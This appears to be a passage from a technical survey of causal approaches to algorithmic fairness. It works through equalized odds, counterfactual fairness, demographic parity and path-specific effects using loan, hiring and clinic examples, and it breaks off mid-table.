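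A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, but Baer and colleagues think this example has made the condition look better than it is. An outcome usually contains noise that nobody can predict, so the best attainable predictor is the expected value of Y given A and the features, which they call the signal. The signal usually fails equalized odds, so they propose "parity by signal", which requires Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same signal.

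### Two models with identical data

In each small model, someone who knows the graph can see why the conditions disagree. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the data alone may not be enough to determine whether a path condition holds. Their theorem covers observational criteria, which depend only on the joint distribution of A, Y, the features and the prediction. Even with the designated mediators chosen, no such criterion can generally determine whether the path condition holds for the most accurate predictor, or for the most accurate predictor among those that satisfy equalized odds.

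The proof uses two models from Hardt and colleagues, which we can read as descriptions of loan applicants. In the wealth model, A influences X₁, an applicant's wealth, which determines the chance of repaying. In the record model, A influences Y directly, and Y affects X₂, a record of the applicant's financial activity. Each model also has one feature computed from the others by simple arithmetic. A and Y are −1 or 1, all normal distributions have variance 1, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so σ(2) is about 0.88.

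| Wealth model | Record model |
|---|---|
| A is −1 or 1 with equal probability | A is −1 or 1 with equal probability |
| X₁ is normal with mean A + 1 with probability σ(2A), and otherwise normal with mean A − 1 | Y = 1 with probability σ(2A), and otherwise −1 |
| Y = 1 with probability σ(2X₁), and otherwise −1 | X₂ = Y + N, where N is normal with mean 0 |
| X₂ = X₁ − A | X₁ = A + X₂ |

The joint distribution of A, Y, X₁ and X₂ is the same in both models. To show this, we can build it up one variable at a time:

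- **A** has the same distribution by construction.
- **X₁ given A.** In the record model, X₁ = A + Y + N. This is normal with mean A + 1 when Y = 1, which has probability σ(2A), and normal with mean A − 1 otherwise. That is the wealth model's equation for X₁.
- **Y given A and X₁.** In the record model, the odds that Y = 1 rather than −1 are e^(2A) before we see X₂. Seeing X₂ multiplies them by the ratio of two normal densities, with means 1 and −1, which is e^(2X₂). The result is e^(2A + 2X₂) = e^(2X₁), so the probability that Y = 1 is σ(2X₁), as in the wealth model.
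- **X₂** equals X₁ − A in both models.

In both models, the probability of repaying rises with X₁ and, given X₁, depends on nothing else, so the most accurate predictor is the score Ŷ = X₁. A lender turns this score into decisions by choosing a threshold. In the record model, X₂ depends on A only through Y, so the score Ŷ = X₂ satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues show that no score satisfying equalized odds is more accurate. Both results also hold in the wealth model because the two models have the same joint distribution.

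The two scores have very different error rates. If the lender approves everyone with X₁ above 0, the true positive rates are 98 percent for A = 1 and 50 percent for A = −1, and the false positive rates are 50 and 2 percent. If it approves everyone with X₂ above 0, the true positive rate is 84 percent and the false positive rate is 16 percent in both groups.

### Which designated mediators the theorem needs

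In the wealth model, A influences the most accurate predictor along A → X₁ → Ŷ. In the record model, the lender can compute the same score as Ŷ = A + X₂, so A influences it along A → Ŷ and A → Y → X₂ → Ŷ. Kilbertus and colleagues designate X₁, so the path condition holds in the wealth model and fails in the record model.

This works only if the lender in the record model takes A and X₂ as inputs, but the proof sets Ŷ = X₁ in both models. If X₁ were the only input, every directed path would pass through it in both graphs, and the path condition would hold in both. The scores are the same in either case, so we can't tell from the data which inputs the lender used, but we can tell from the lender's code.

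For the equalized-odds predictor, Ŷ = X₂, designating X₁ does not work at all. In the wealth model, the path A → X₂ → Ŷ avoids X₁. In the record model, the only directed path is A → Y → X₂ → Ŷ, which avoids X₁ too. The path condition therefore fails in both models. Kilbertus and colleagues call this part of the proof immediate, as does Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), but it needs another choice of mediator. Designating Y is enough, because X₂ depends on A only through Y in the record model, while no path from A to X₂ passes through Y in the wealth model. If we designate both X₁ and Y, the theorem holds for both predictors:

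| Designated mediators | Most accurate: wealth model | Most accurate: record model | Equalized odds: wealth model | Equalized odds: record model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Y | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| X₁ and Y | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |

In the record model, satisfying equalized odds therefore means ignoring A and using only the applicant's financial record, whereas in the wealth model it means using A to set different standards, since X₂ is above 0 only when wealth is above A. Two applicants with wealth of 0 are equally likely to repay, but the lender approves the one with A = −1 and rejects the one with A = 1. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination" and defend it on the grounds that it moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the lender, who can reduce that uncertainty by finding better features.

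Parity by signal cannot distinguish the models either. The signal depends only on X₁ in both, so the score X₁ passes even in the record model. Computing that score from A and X₂, as the record model requires, amounts to what Hardt and colleagues call profiling. They conclude that passing or failing an oblivious criterion does not prove a predictor fair or unfair.

### Why tuned predictors violate faithfulness

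Faithfulness rules out the cancellation and perfect-forecast models because each has an open path that produces no dependence. It still allows the common-cause and collider models, where an open path produces dependence but is not directed.

The theorem also depends on violations of faithfulness. In the wealth model, X₂ is independent of A given Y despite the arrow from A to X₂, and in the record model, Y is independent of A given X₁ despite the arrow from A to Y. A researcher who assumed faithfulness would reject both graphs, including the true one. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that under faithfulness, the independences in the data would narrow down the possible graphs and sometimes determine whether the path condition holds.

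Their own example also shows how designing a predictor creates faithfulness violations. Without the feature calculated from the others, the wealth model becomes the chain A → X₁ → Y and the record model becomes A → Y → X₂, and both chains are faithful. The violation appears only when someone computes a score with the highest possible accuracy or with equal error rates.

A linear predictor shows why tuning has this effect. Let X = αA + N, with α not zero, and let Ŷ = λ₁X + λ₂A. Then Ŷ = (αλ₁ + λ₂)A + λ₁N, so demographic parity requires λ₂ = −αλ₁. Training the model subject to demographic parity forces the weights to satisfy this equation. The only solution with no directed path from A to Ŷ is λ₁ = λ₂ = 0, which gives everyone the same prediction. Every other solution is therefore unfaithful to a graph in which A and X are inputs to Ŷ.

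Baer and colleagues argue that when the features are causes of the label and A influences the label, a predictor that uses those features can likewise satisfy equalized odds only by violating faithfulness. They derive such a predictor for a credit rating X that is normally distributed in each group. In the simplest case, X has variance 1 and a mean μ_A that depends on the group, and Y is X plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The score 2X − μ_A then satisfies equalized odds because, given Y, it is normally distributed with mean Y and variance 2 in both groups. Two people with the same rating receive different scores if their groups have different average ratings. If the ratings in one group are more spread out, the designer also has to add random noise to that group's scores so that its errors are as large as the other group's. Baer and colleagues consider this counterproductive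 and count it against equalized odds.

Results that equate a group criterion with an absence of influence therefore need to rule out this problem by assumption. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, assume faithfulness to identify graphs on which the two conditions agree.

### Whether each criterion fits only certain graphs

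Saravanakumar (2020), in *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness*, uses causal graphs to explain why the standard criteria conflict. The argument assumes that Y depends on A and that Ŷ depends on Y, and assigns each criterion its own graphs:

- **Demographic parity** holds in only one kind of graph, where Y is a collider between A and Ŷ.
- **Equalized odds** holds in three kinds, where Y is the middle of a chain between A and Ŷ, in either direction, or their common cause.
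- **Predictive parity**, which is calibration for a yes-or-no prediction, holds in three kinds, with Ŷ in the middle instead of Y.

No graph is on more than one list, so Saravanakumar concludes that no two of the criteria can hold together.

The argument omits faithfulness, and without it every list has counterexamples. If we add Y = X to the cancellation model, demographic parity holds and both assumptions are satisfied, but Y is not on any path between A and Ŷ. In the wealth model, X₂ satisfies equalized odds, but Y is not on any path between A and X₂. The graphs for predictive parity have a more basic problem because each needs an arrow out of Ŷ. A predictor that affects nothing else has no such arrow, yet the score X₁ is calibrated in both the wealth model and the record model.

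The argument would also wrongly rule out the earlier example with low, middling and high job performance, in which demographic parity and equalized odds both hold. Saravanakumar says that using a binary label involves no loss of generality, and the reasoning about graphs never uses the fact that Y has only two values. The two criteria do conflict for binary labels, but this follows from the formula for selection rates, not from the shape of the graph. Assuming faithfulness would correct the lists for demographic parity and equalized odds, but it is a poor assumption for a predictor that someone has tuned to satisfy either criterion.

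## When a group criterion does amount to an absence of influence

A group criterion can still coincide with an absence of influence if we know enough about how A and the label came to be associated. In some causal graphs, any prediction that A does not influence satisfies demographic parity, and in others it satisfies equalized odds or calibration. The results that match graphs to criteria rely on counterfactual fairness, which defines "no influence" for one person.

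### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* calls a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, and every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ₀ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ₁ = y | X = x, A = a)

To compute either side, we infer the person's noise terms from x and a, set A to 0 or 1, and rerun the structural equations with the same noise terms. Features that A influences may change as a result.

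The paper gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People with A = 1 also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose a person's liking for red cars is X = A + U and their accident rate is Y = U, where U is aggressiveness and has the same variance as A. If the insurer predicts accidents from X alone, linear regression gives Ŷ = X/2 plus a constant, so a person's prediction would be half a unit higher with A = 1 than with A = 0. This unfairness comes from leaving A out of the inputs, because if the insurer also uses A, regression gives Ŷ = X − A = U, which is counterfactually fair.

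A prediction computed only from variables that A does not influence is always counterfactually fair. The path condition with no designated mediator therefore implies counterfactual fairness. The converse fails because influences can cancel within each person, as they do in X − A. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives another example, in which A adds 2 to a whole number and the output depends only on whether the number is odd or even.

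Such exceptions are rare when all variables are discrete. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost every discrete model, a predictor computed from features other than A is counterfactually fair only if it ignores every feature that A influences. ("Almost every" means that if we picked the model's probabilities at random, the chance of picking an exception would be zero.) If A influences all the features, only a constant prediction qualifies.

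The definition compares only probabilities, so the department that admits men on heads and women on tails is counterfactually fair, since every applicant has a 50 percent chance whatever their sex. A stricter version requires Ŷ₀ = Ŷ₁ for each person, and the department fails it. *Counterfactual Fairness* mentions this version but does not adopt it. Fawkes and Evans show that the two versions are equivalent if the features alone determine the prediction.

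### Causal direction and the matching criterion

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers whose output should not change when some irrelevant aspect of the text does. If that aspect is a sensitive attribute A, their requirement is counterfactual fairness. They split the features into parts according to what A influences. Let W be the part that A does not influence. A counterfactually fair predictor is then a function of W.

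Whether W is independent of A depends on why A and the label Y are associated. Suppose W causes Y, and A and Y share an unobserved common cause U. The path W → Y ← U → A is closed because Y is a collider, so any function of W satisfies demographic parity. If Y instead causes W, the path is W ← Y ← U → A, which is open until we condition on Y. A function of W then satisfies equalized odds but generally not demographic parity. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could start from counterfactual fairness and use the graph to choose the group criterion, but they leave open whether this is ethically sound.

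Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, reached equalized odds differently, by studying how well a model performs when the population changes. In their example, a model looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia and sex both affect the image. They are associated in the hospital's records, but neither causes the other. If the model satisfies equalized odds, its average error stays the same when that association changes, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia does not. This is because average error is a weighted average over four groups (men and women, with and without pneumonia). A change in the association moves weight between the sexes within each diagnosis, where the model's average error is the same for both.

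They also prove that the most accurate predictor with this kind of stability satisfies equalized odds. The proof assumes that we can use the image to recover the features that pneumonia affects, without interference from sex. They say this assumption is plausible for pneumonia and sex but not for heart conditions and age, because the same heart condition looks very different on a child's electrocardiogram than on an adult's.

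### Measurement error and selection

Anthis and Veitch extended these results to calibration and to a general rule for reading the matching criterion off a graph. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- **A has no causes in the model.** This excludes common causes of A and the features, such as region of upbringing in the hiring example.
- **The association between A and Y is "purely spurious".** Once we know A and W, the rest of X gives no further information about Y. Anthis and Veitch also take this to mean that changing A would not change the outcome itself.
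- **Faithfulness** holds between A, Y and the prediction.

Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity if no open path connects W to A. It is equivalent to equalized odds if conditioning on Y leaves no open path between W and A, and to calibration if conditioning on W leaves no open path between Y and A. Anthis and Veitch apply these conditions to three common problems with data. In the graphs below, Y is the recorded label, Y* is the actual outcome, and S indicates whether a person was included in the dataset. Everyone in the dataset has S = 1, so any analysis of the data conditions on S.

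| Problem | Path between W and A | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | W → Y* → Y ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | W ← Y → S ← A | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | W → S ← A, with W → Y | Calibration |

A small numerical example illustrates the rule for each problem. In all three examples, half the people in each group have W = 1, and the prediction is Ŷ = W.

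**Measurement error.** A court predicts reoffending, and W = 1 means a defendant is young. In both groups, 60 percent of young defendants and 20 percent of older ones reoffend. The police record 80 percent of the offences by people with A = 1 but 40 percent of those by people with A = 0. The path from W to A is closed at the recorded label, so demographic parity holds.

**Selection on the label.** Half of each group has a disease, and W is a test result that is correct 80 percent of the time. People with A = 1 are well off, and 80 percent of them get tested whether or not they are ill. Among people with A = 0, 80 percent of the ill and 20 percent of the healthy get tested. The data include only people who were tested, so 50 percent of the well-off people in the data are ill, compared with 80 percent of the others. A and W are associated only through disease status, Y, so equalized odds holds.

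**Selection on predictors.** A bank predicts repayment, and W = 1 means a person has a steady job. In both groups, 80 percent of people with a steady job would repay a loan, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The bank attracts 80 percent of people with A = 1. It attracts 80 percent of those with A = 0 who have a steady job, but 20 percent of those who don't. Its customers with A = 0 are more likely to have a steady job, but customers with the same job status are equally likely to repay in both groups, so calibration holds.

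| | Measurement error: A = 0 / A = 1 | Selection on the label: A = 0 / A = 1 | Selection on predictors: A = 0 / A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | **50% / 50%** | 68% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| True positive rate | 75% / 75% | **80% / 80%** | 94% / 80% |
| False positive rate | 45% / 38% | **20% / 20%** | 50% / 20% |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 24% / 48% | 94% / 80% | **80% / 80%** |

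A does not influence any of these predictions, but each predictor fails two of the three criteria. An auditor who applied the same criterion to all three cases would find discrimination in two of them.

In this graph, a counterfactually fair predictor is calibrated only if it keeps all the information in W that bears on repayment. If the bank approves every customer, its decisions are counterfactually fair but not calibrated, because 68 percent of approved customers with A = 0 would repay, compared with 50 percent of those with A = 1. The other two results, unlike calibration, hold for any function of W.

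### From the criterion back to the absence of influence

The table illustrates only one direction of the equivalence, that counterfactual fairness implies the group criterion. The other direction depends on faithfulness, under which an open path produces dependence. If the court also used past arrests, which A influences, it would open the path A → arrests → Ŷ, and demographic parity would fail. So if the court's predictions satisfy demographic parity, it cannot be using arrests.

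Anthis and Veitch propose that a designer identify the graph, look up the matching criterion, and enforce it with existing tools for group fairness. But a tool that tunes a predictor to meet a criterion may produce a predictor in which influences cancel, which violates faithfulness. Veitch and colleagues are more cautious about their own results and call the independence condition "necessary but not sufficient".

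They also tested the method on product reviews, using the language model BERT. For each review they tossed a virtual coin and, depending on the result, attached a meaningless string of letters to common words such as "the". They chose the data so that the coin was associated with the review's score, which the model had to predict. Since they knew how the coin had altered each text, they could undo this and check whether the prediction changed.

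The score is a cause of the text, so the matching criterion is independence given the label. Penalising the model in training for violating this criterion reduced the share of predictions that flipped to 1.4 percent. Penalising violations of the criterion analogous to demographic parity reduced the share to 2.8 percent at best, and also reduced accuracy. In another test, the model had to predict a product's category from unaltered reviews, and the irrelevant attribute was whether the review was positive or negative. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty. The matching criterion was thus a useful guide in these tests, but it did not guarantee that the irrelevant attribute had no influence.

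### Two readings of equalized odds

In the example with selection on the label, equalized odds holds because A has no influence on the prediction. In the earlier clinic model, it holds even though sex influences the diagnosis through the disease. The two situations can produce identical records.

Of the people who came to that clinic, 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women were ill. One explanation is that sex affects who gets the disease, in which case A → Y → X → Ŷ is a directed path. Another is that half of the men and half of the women in town are ill, but the clinic sees 60 percent of ill men, 40 percent of healthy men, 40 percent of ill women and 60 percent of healthy women. Then, too, 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women who come are ill. The test works the same way in both cases, so the selection rates and error rates are also the same.

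| | Sex affects the disease | Sex affects who comes to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Holds | Holds |
| Path condition with Y designated | Holds | Holds |
| Path condition with no designated mediator | Fails | Holds |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Holds |

Hardt and colleagues' description of equalized odds, in which Ŷ may depend on A only through the target variable, fits the left-hand column. Someone who defends the clinic on those grounds has to argue that it is acceptable for sex to affect a diagnosis by affecting who is ill. This is easy to argue for a disease, but harder when the label is an arrest or a job evaluation. In the right-hand column, there is no influence to defend because the gap in diagnoses comes from an unrepresentative sample. Data from outside the clinic could help distinguish the two cases. If the clinic screened the whole town, the gap would disappear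 in the right-hand case.

The theorem covers only the right-hand column, because it assumes that A does not affect the outcome. *Counterfactual Fairness* treats such an effect as normal. It argues that demographic attributes rarely share causes with the label, so if A and Y are associated, A is probably a cause of Y. A designer should then not base decisions on Y at all, and should aim for a function of variables that A does not influence. Anthis and Veitch add measurement error and selection as possible explanations of the association. Whether they apply depends on the dataset.

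### The Adult experiment

Anthis and Veitch also argue that counterfactual fairness need not reduce accuracy if the goal is to predict well in an unbiased population. They prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in the biased data is also the most accurate predictor overall in the population without selection. This holds for selection on predictors, and for selection on the label if the overall share of positive labels is the same in both populations. They have no such result for measurement error, because the training data do not include the correct labels.

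They illustrated both theorems with Adult, a public dataset of US census records used to predict income. They gave each person a made-up attribute A at random. For people with A = 1, they set the race field to "Other" 80 percent of the time, so that A influenced one of the features. The result was the unbiased target population. They then made three biased versions of it, one for each problem, and trained several predictors on each. The naive predictor used A and X, and the unaware predictor used only X. To get a counterfactually fair predictor, they ran the naive one twice for each person, with A set to 0 and then to 1, and averaged the results, weighted by each group's share of the target population.

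The averaging works because, for a purely spurious association, the ideal naive prediction depends only on W and A. Averaging over A leaves a function of W. The gaps between the groups for this predictor were as follows:

| Bias in the data | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | **−0.0005** | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 0.132 | **−0.002** | 0.223 |
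| Selection on predictors | 0.143 | 0.079 | **0.004** |

In each row, the gap is close to zero for the matching criterion and much larger for the other two. The accuracies in the target population were closer together:

| Bias in the data | Naive | Unaware | Counterfactually fair | Trained on the target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
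| Selection on predictors | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With selection on the label, the counterfactually fair predictor was about one point more accurate than the naive one and matched a model trained on unbiased data, although it had been less accurate in the biased data (86.1 percent against 87.7 percent). With measurement error, it was again more accurate than the naive predictor, but almost five points less accurate than the model trained on unbiased data. With selection on predictors, it made no difference, as expected, because A adds no information about the label once W is known, so using A would not improve the naive predictor.

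The experiment tests the theorems on data built to satisfy their assumptions, so it gives no evidence about how often real datasets satisfy those assumptions. It also starts from a counterfactually fair predictor and measures the group criteria, and therefore does not test the proposal to obtain counterfactual fairness by enforcing a group criterion.

### Whether counterfactual fairness is demographic parity

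Rosenblatt and Witter claim that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, and their claim does not depend on the causal graph. They think researchers have been wrong to celebrate counterfactual fairness and dismiss demographic parity as simplistic.

Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity assumes that A is independent of the background variables. Suppose everyone with A = 1 would have had the same chance of each prediction with A = 0. Then the predictions in group 1 have the same distribution as they would if we changed everyone in it to A = 0. Since the two groups have the same mix of background variables, this is also the distribution of predictions in group 0.

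For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define a new latent variable u as its output. Their new predictor returns u unchanged. By parity, u is independent of A. Changing A while holding u fixed does not change the output, so they conclude that the new predictor is counterfactually fair. This "trivial modification", as they call it, leaves every prediction the same.

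Silva objects that u is only a number computed from a person's features and attribute. Holding it fixed makes sense only if the person's u would have been the same with a different A, and parity gives no reason to think so. Nilforoshan and colleagues showed a related result, that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge this result but reply that they consider a different setting, in which one has only the predictor and may choose the model. But a model chosen to make a predictor look fair is not evidence about what would have happened to anyone if their A had been different.

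Silva's counterexample, described earlier, is the predictor Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A, which standardises X by the mean and standard deviation of the person's own group. One of the simple algorithms that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend does much the same thing. It standardises scores within each group and then puts them on a common scale.

Whether this predictor is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between X₀ and X₁. For someone whose actual prediction is z, the prediction with a different A is normally distributed with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². If an employer accepts everyone above their own group's mean, half of each group gets in whatever ρ is. The share of people who would have received a different decision with a different A is arccos(ρ)/π:

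| Correlation ρ | Share whose decision would change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

Fawkes and Evans show that the problem does not depend on normal distributions. Suppose A is assigned at random and 30 percent of each group is accepted. Some people would be accepted only if A = 1, and others only if A = 0. Parity requires these two kinds of people to be equally common, but each could make up anywhere from 0 to 30 percent of the population. The share of people whose decision depends on A could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. With an acceptance rate of 50 percent, the range is 0 to 100 percent. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences in the data narrows this range in general.

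The equation X = αA + N avoids the problem only because it gives each person the same noise term for both values of A. Silva points out that if each person instead had a separate noise term for each value, the data would look the same, even in an experiment.

The standardised predictor does not contradict Anthis and Veitch, because their faithfulness assumption excludes it. Silva still names their paper as one readers should check for missing assumptions.

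### The direction that survives

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under suitable conditions. One condition is that A shares no causes with the other variables behind the prediction. The employer who used only test scores did not meet it, because region affected both religion and the scores. Fawkes and Evans prove a weaker result that covers this case. They show that a counterfactually fair prediction is independent of A within each level of a set of variables that suffices for back-door adjustment. Region is sufficient in the hiring example. Selection must also be absent, since selection rates differed between groups among both the tested patients and the bank's customers, although A influenced neither prediction.

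A lemma in an appendix to *Counterfactual Fairness* gives the other condition. A predictor satisfies demographic parity if A and X determine all the background variables it uses, and any observed variables it uses are independent of A given those background variables. In the insurance example, the insurer can calculate a driver's aggressiveness exactly, since U = X − A. Aggressiveness is independent of A, so the predictions are too.

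If the designer must estimate the background variables, parity may not hold. Suppose half of each group is skilled, and exactly the skilled people in group 0 pass a test, but everyone in group 1 passes it. The estimated probability of being skilled is then 0 or 1 in group 0, and 0.5 for everyone in group 1. The average is 0.5 in both groups, but an employer who accepts anyone with a probability of at least 0.5 accepts half of group 0 and all of group 1.

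This direction of the equivalence means that, under these conditions, a predictor that fails demographic parity either is not counterfactually fair or relies on a wrong causal model. Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity for the Berkeley graph without common causes. Admissions there failed demographic parity by almost 10 percentage points, so they were not counterfactually fair under that model, even if the committees ignored sex, because counterfactual fairness also rules out influence through choice of department.

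Rosenblatt and Witter applied a similar test to data on American law students, using methods from *Counterfactual Fairness* to predict first-year grades. One method assumes that test scores and earlier grades are each the sum of a group effect and a person's own noise term, and it predicts from the noise terms. Its predictions differed clearly between groups defined by race and sex (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Another method, based on a single latent variable for knowledge, showed no detectable difference (p = 0.95). Rosenblatt and Witter say the noise-term method "ostensibly satisfies counterfactual fairness" but not demographic parity. Silva replies that this is meaningless if the causal model is wrong. By the lemma, correct noise terms would have produced parity, so the lack of parity is evidence against the assumption that group effects add to each person's noise.

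### Replies since 2024

Even after Silva's reply, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the claim of equivalence as established and concludes that counterfactual fairness has the same weaknesses as demographic parity for monitoring models.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, agree with Silva that overall parity is not enough, but they prove a positive result in its place. In their example, a student's ability V is independent of sex. Ability, sex and chance events together produce the student's coursework, from which a model predicts later grades. They show that the model is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity among students of the same ability:

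Ŷ ⊥ A | V

The result assumes that we can calculate V from a student's coursework and sex. It also modifies the definition of the counterfactual. In the original, a student keeps the same noise terms when A changes. Generali Lince and colleagues keep only ability fixed and redraw the chance events, arguing that a distracting neighbour on the day of an assignment is not part of who the student is. The correlation ρ between a student's two possible results then no longer matters, because the new definition does not compare them under the same chance events.

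What the designer includes in V determines how strict this condition is. If V has no bearing on coursework, the condition is ordinary demographic parity. If V and sex completely determine coursework, nothing remains to redraw, so each student's prediction must be the same whatever their sex.

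## Measuring how much influence travels along each path

A path condition is either met or violated, so a lender whose model takes a fraction of a point off every woman's score violates it just as a lender who rejects all women does. To compare the two lenders, or to divide an observed gap among its causes, we have to measure how much influence travels along each path.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

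Suppose an employer considers both an applicant's sex (A, with 1 for men) and whether they have a relevant degree (M). The graph has two directed paths, A → Ŷ and A → M → Ŷ, and no common causes. Sixty percent of men and 40 percent of women have a relevant degree. The employer accepts applicants at these rates:

| | No relevant degree | Relevant degree |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 80% |
| Women | 20% | 40% |

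Overall, the employer accepts 60 percent of men and 28 percent of women. Since there are no common causes, the whole 32-point gap is an effect of sex.

We can isolate the arrow A → Ŷ by holding the mediator fixed. This gives the controlled direct effect, but its size depends on the value at which we fix the mediator. It is 10 points if nobody has a relevant degree and 40 points if everybody does. The indirect effect is even harder to isolate, because the arrow A → Ŷ has no variable on it that we could hold fixed to block it.

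Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), solved both problems by letting each person keep the mediator value they would naturally have had. Let M(a) be a person's degree status if their sex were a. Then Ŷ(a, M(a′)) is the prediction they would get if the employer treated them as having sex a while their degree status stayed as it would be with sex a′. Ŷ(a) is the prediction when both follow a, which earlier sections wrote as Ŷₐ. With E for the average over the population, the natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) of changing A from 0 to 1 are

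NDE = E[Ŷ(1, M(0))] − E[Ŷ(0)]

NIE = E[Ŷ(0, M(1))] − E[Ŷ(0)]

According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the direct effect in 1992 under the name "pure" direct effect, and Pearl adopted the definition but changed the name.

For the employer, four averages are enough to compute everything:

| Employer treats applicants as | Applicants have degrees as often as | Acceptance rate |
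|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28% |
| Men | Women | 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50% |
| Women | Men | 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32% |
| Men | Men | 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60% |

The natural direct effect is 50 − 28 = 22 points and the natural indirect effect is 32 − 28 = 4 points. They add up to 26 points, but the total effect is 32. The other 6 points come from an interaction between sex and degree. A relevant degree raises a man's chance by 50 points but a woman's by only 20, so changing both together has a larger effect than the sum of the two separate changes.

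Pearl proves that the total effect, including the interaction, equals the direct effect of changing A from 0 to 1 minus the indirect effect of changing A from 1 to 0. This reverse indirect effect starts from the last row of the table and gives applicants women's degrees, which lowers the rate from 60 to 50 percent. The total effect is therefore 22 − (−10) = 32 percentage points. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

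The natural direct effect matches a test that American courts have used. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race", with everything else unchanged. The natural indirect effect predicts the gap between men and women that would remain if a law stopped employers from learning applicants' sex. In the example, the remaining gap would be 4 points if the employer then treated everyone as it now treats women, and 10 points if it treated everyone as it now treats men.

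A natural direct effect of zero does not prove that the arrow A → Ŷ is missing. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If the patient gets the drug but, as usual, takes no aspirin, the drug has no effect. Its natural direct effect on this patient is therefore zero, even though it has a controlled direct effect when the patient takes aspirin.

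### Estimating the two effects

No ordinary experiment shows Ŷ(1, M(0)) directly. As Robins and Greenland pointed out, we would have to observe the same person twice, once to learn M(0) and again with A set to 1. Pearl shows that we can nevertheless work out the average if no unobserved common causes link A, M and Ŷ:

NDE = Σ_m [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, M = m) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, M = m)] · P(M = m | A = 0)

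This is the average of the controlled direct effects at each level of the mediator, weighted by how common that level is in group 0. Here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 points. For the indirect effect, we keep group 0's acceptance rates and change only the distribution of the mediator.

The direct effect is easier to find when the decision comes from a model that we can run. A woman's recorded degree status is already her M(0), so we can change only the sex in her record and run the model again. For the women in the data, this gives the direct effect exactly, without a causal graph. It does not give the indirect effect, which depends on the degree status each woman would have had as a man.

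### Effects along chosen paths

With several mediators, we may want to measure some of the indirect paths but not others. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* explains a path-specific effect as roughly how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if only that path transmitted the change. The standard example is a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of thrombosis through a blood chemical and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. The employer's score from earlier, −2M₁ + 3M₂, similarly has an effect of −6 through M₁ and +6 through M₂.

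To compute a path-specific effect, we give variables on the chosen paths the values they would have with A = 1. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) specifies that along all other paths, variables behave as if A still had its original value. The same variable may therefore have to pass different values along different arrows.

Measuring the influence along each path lets us object to biased school counselling without objecting to free choice of subject. We could not make this distinction with the path condition. To measure the influence through counselling alone, we let counselling respond to the change in sex, but hold sex at its old value everywhere else.

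### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects are impossible to compute even from unlimited experiments. Suppose A affects whether people take advanced maths at school (R), and maths affects whether they get an engineering degree (V). The employer looks at both:

- A → R → Ŷ
- A → R → V → Ŷ

Someone who accepts the first path but objects to the second might want to know the effect along the second path alone. To measure it, the employer would have to see the maths record a person would have with A = 0 and the degree the same person would have with A = 1. R would therefore have to take its A = 0 value along one arrow and its A = 1 value along the other. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) calls such a variable a recanting witness.

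They prove that the effect is out of reach by constructing two models that agree on the result of every experiment. Adapted to the employer, the models divide the population into three equal parts, which differ in who would take maths:

| | Model 1: if A = 0 | Model 1: if A = 1 | Model 2: if A = 0 | Model 2: if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | Yes | No |
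| Last third | Yes | No | No | No |

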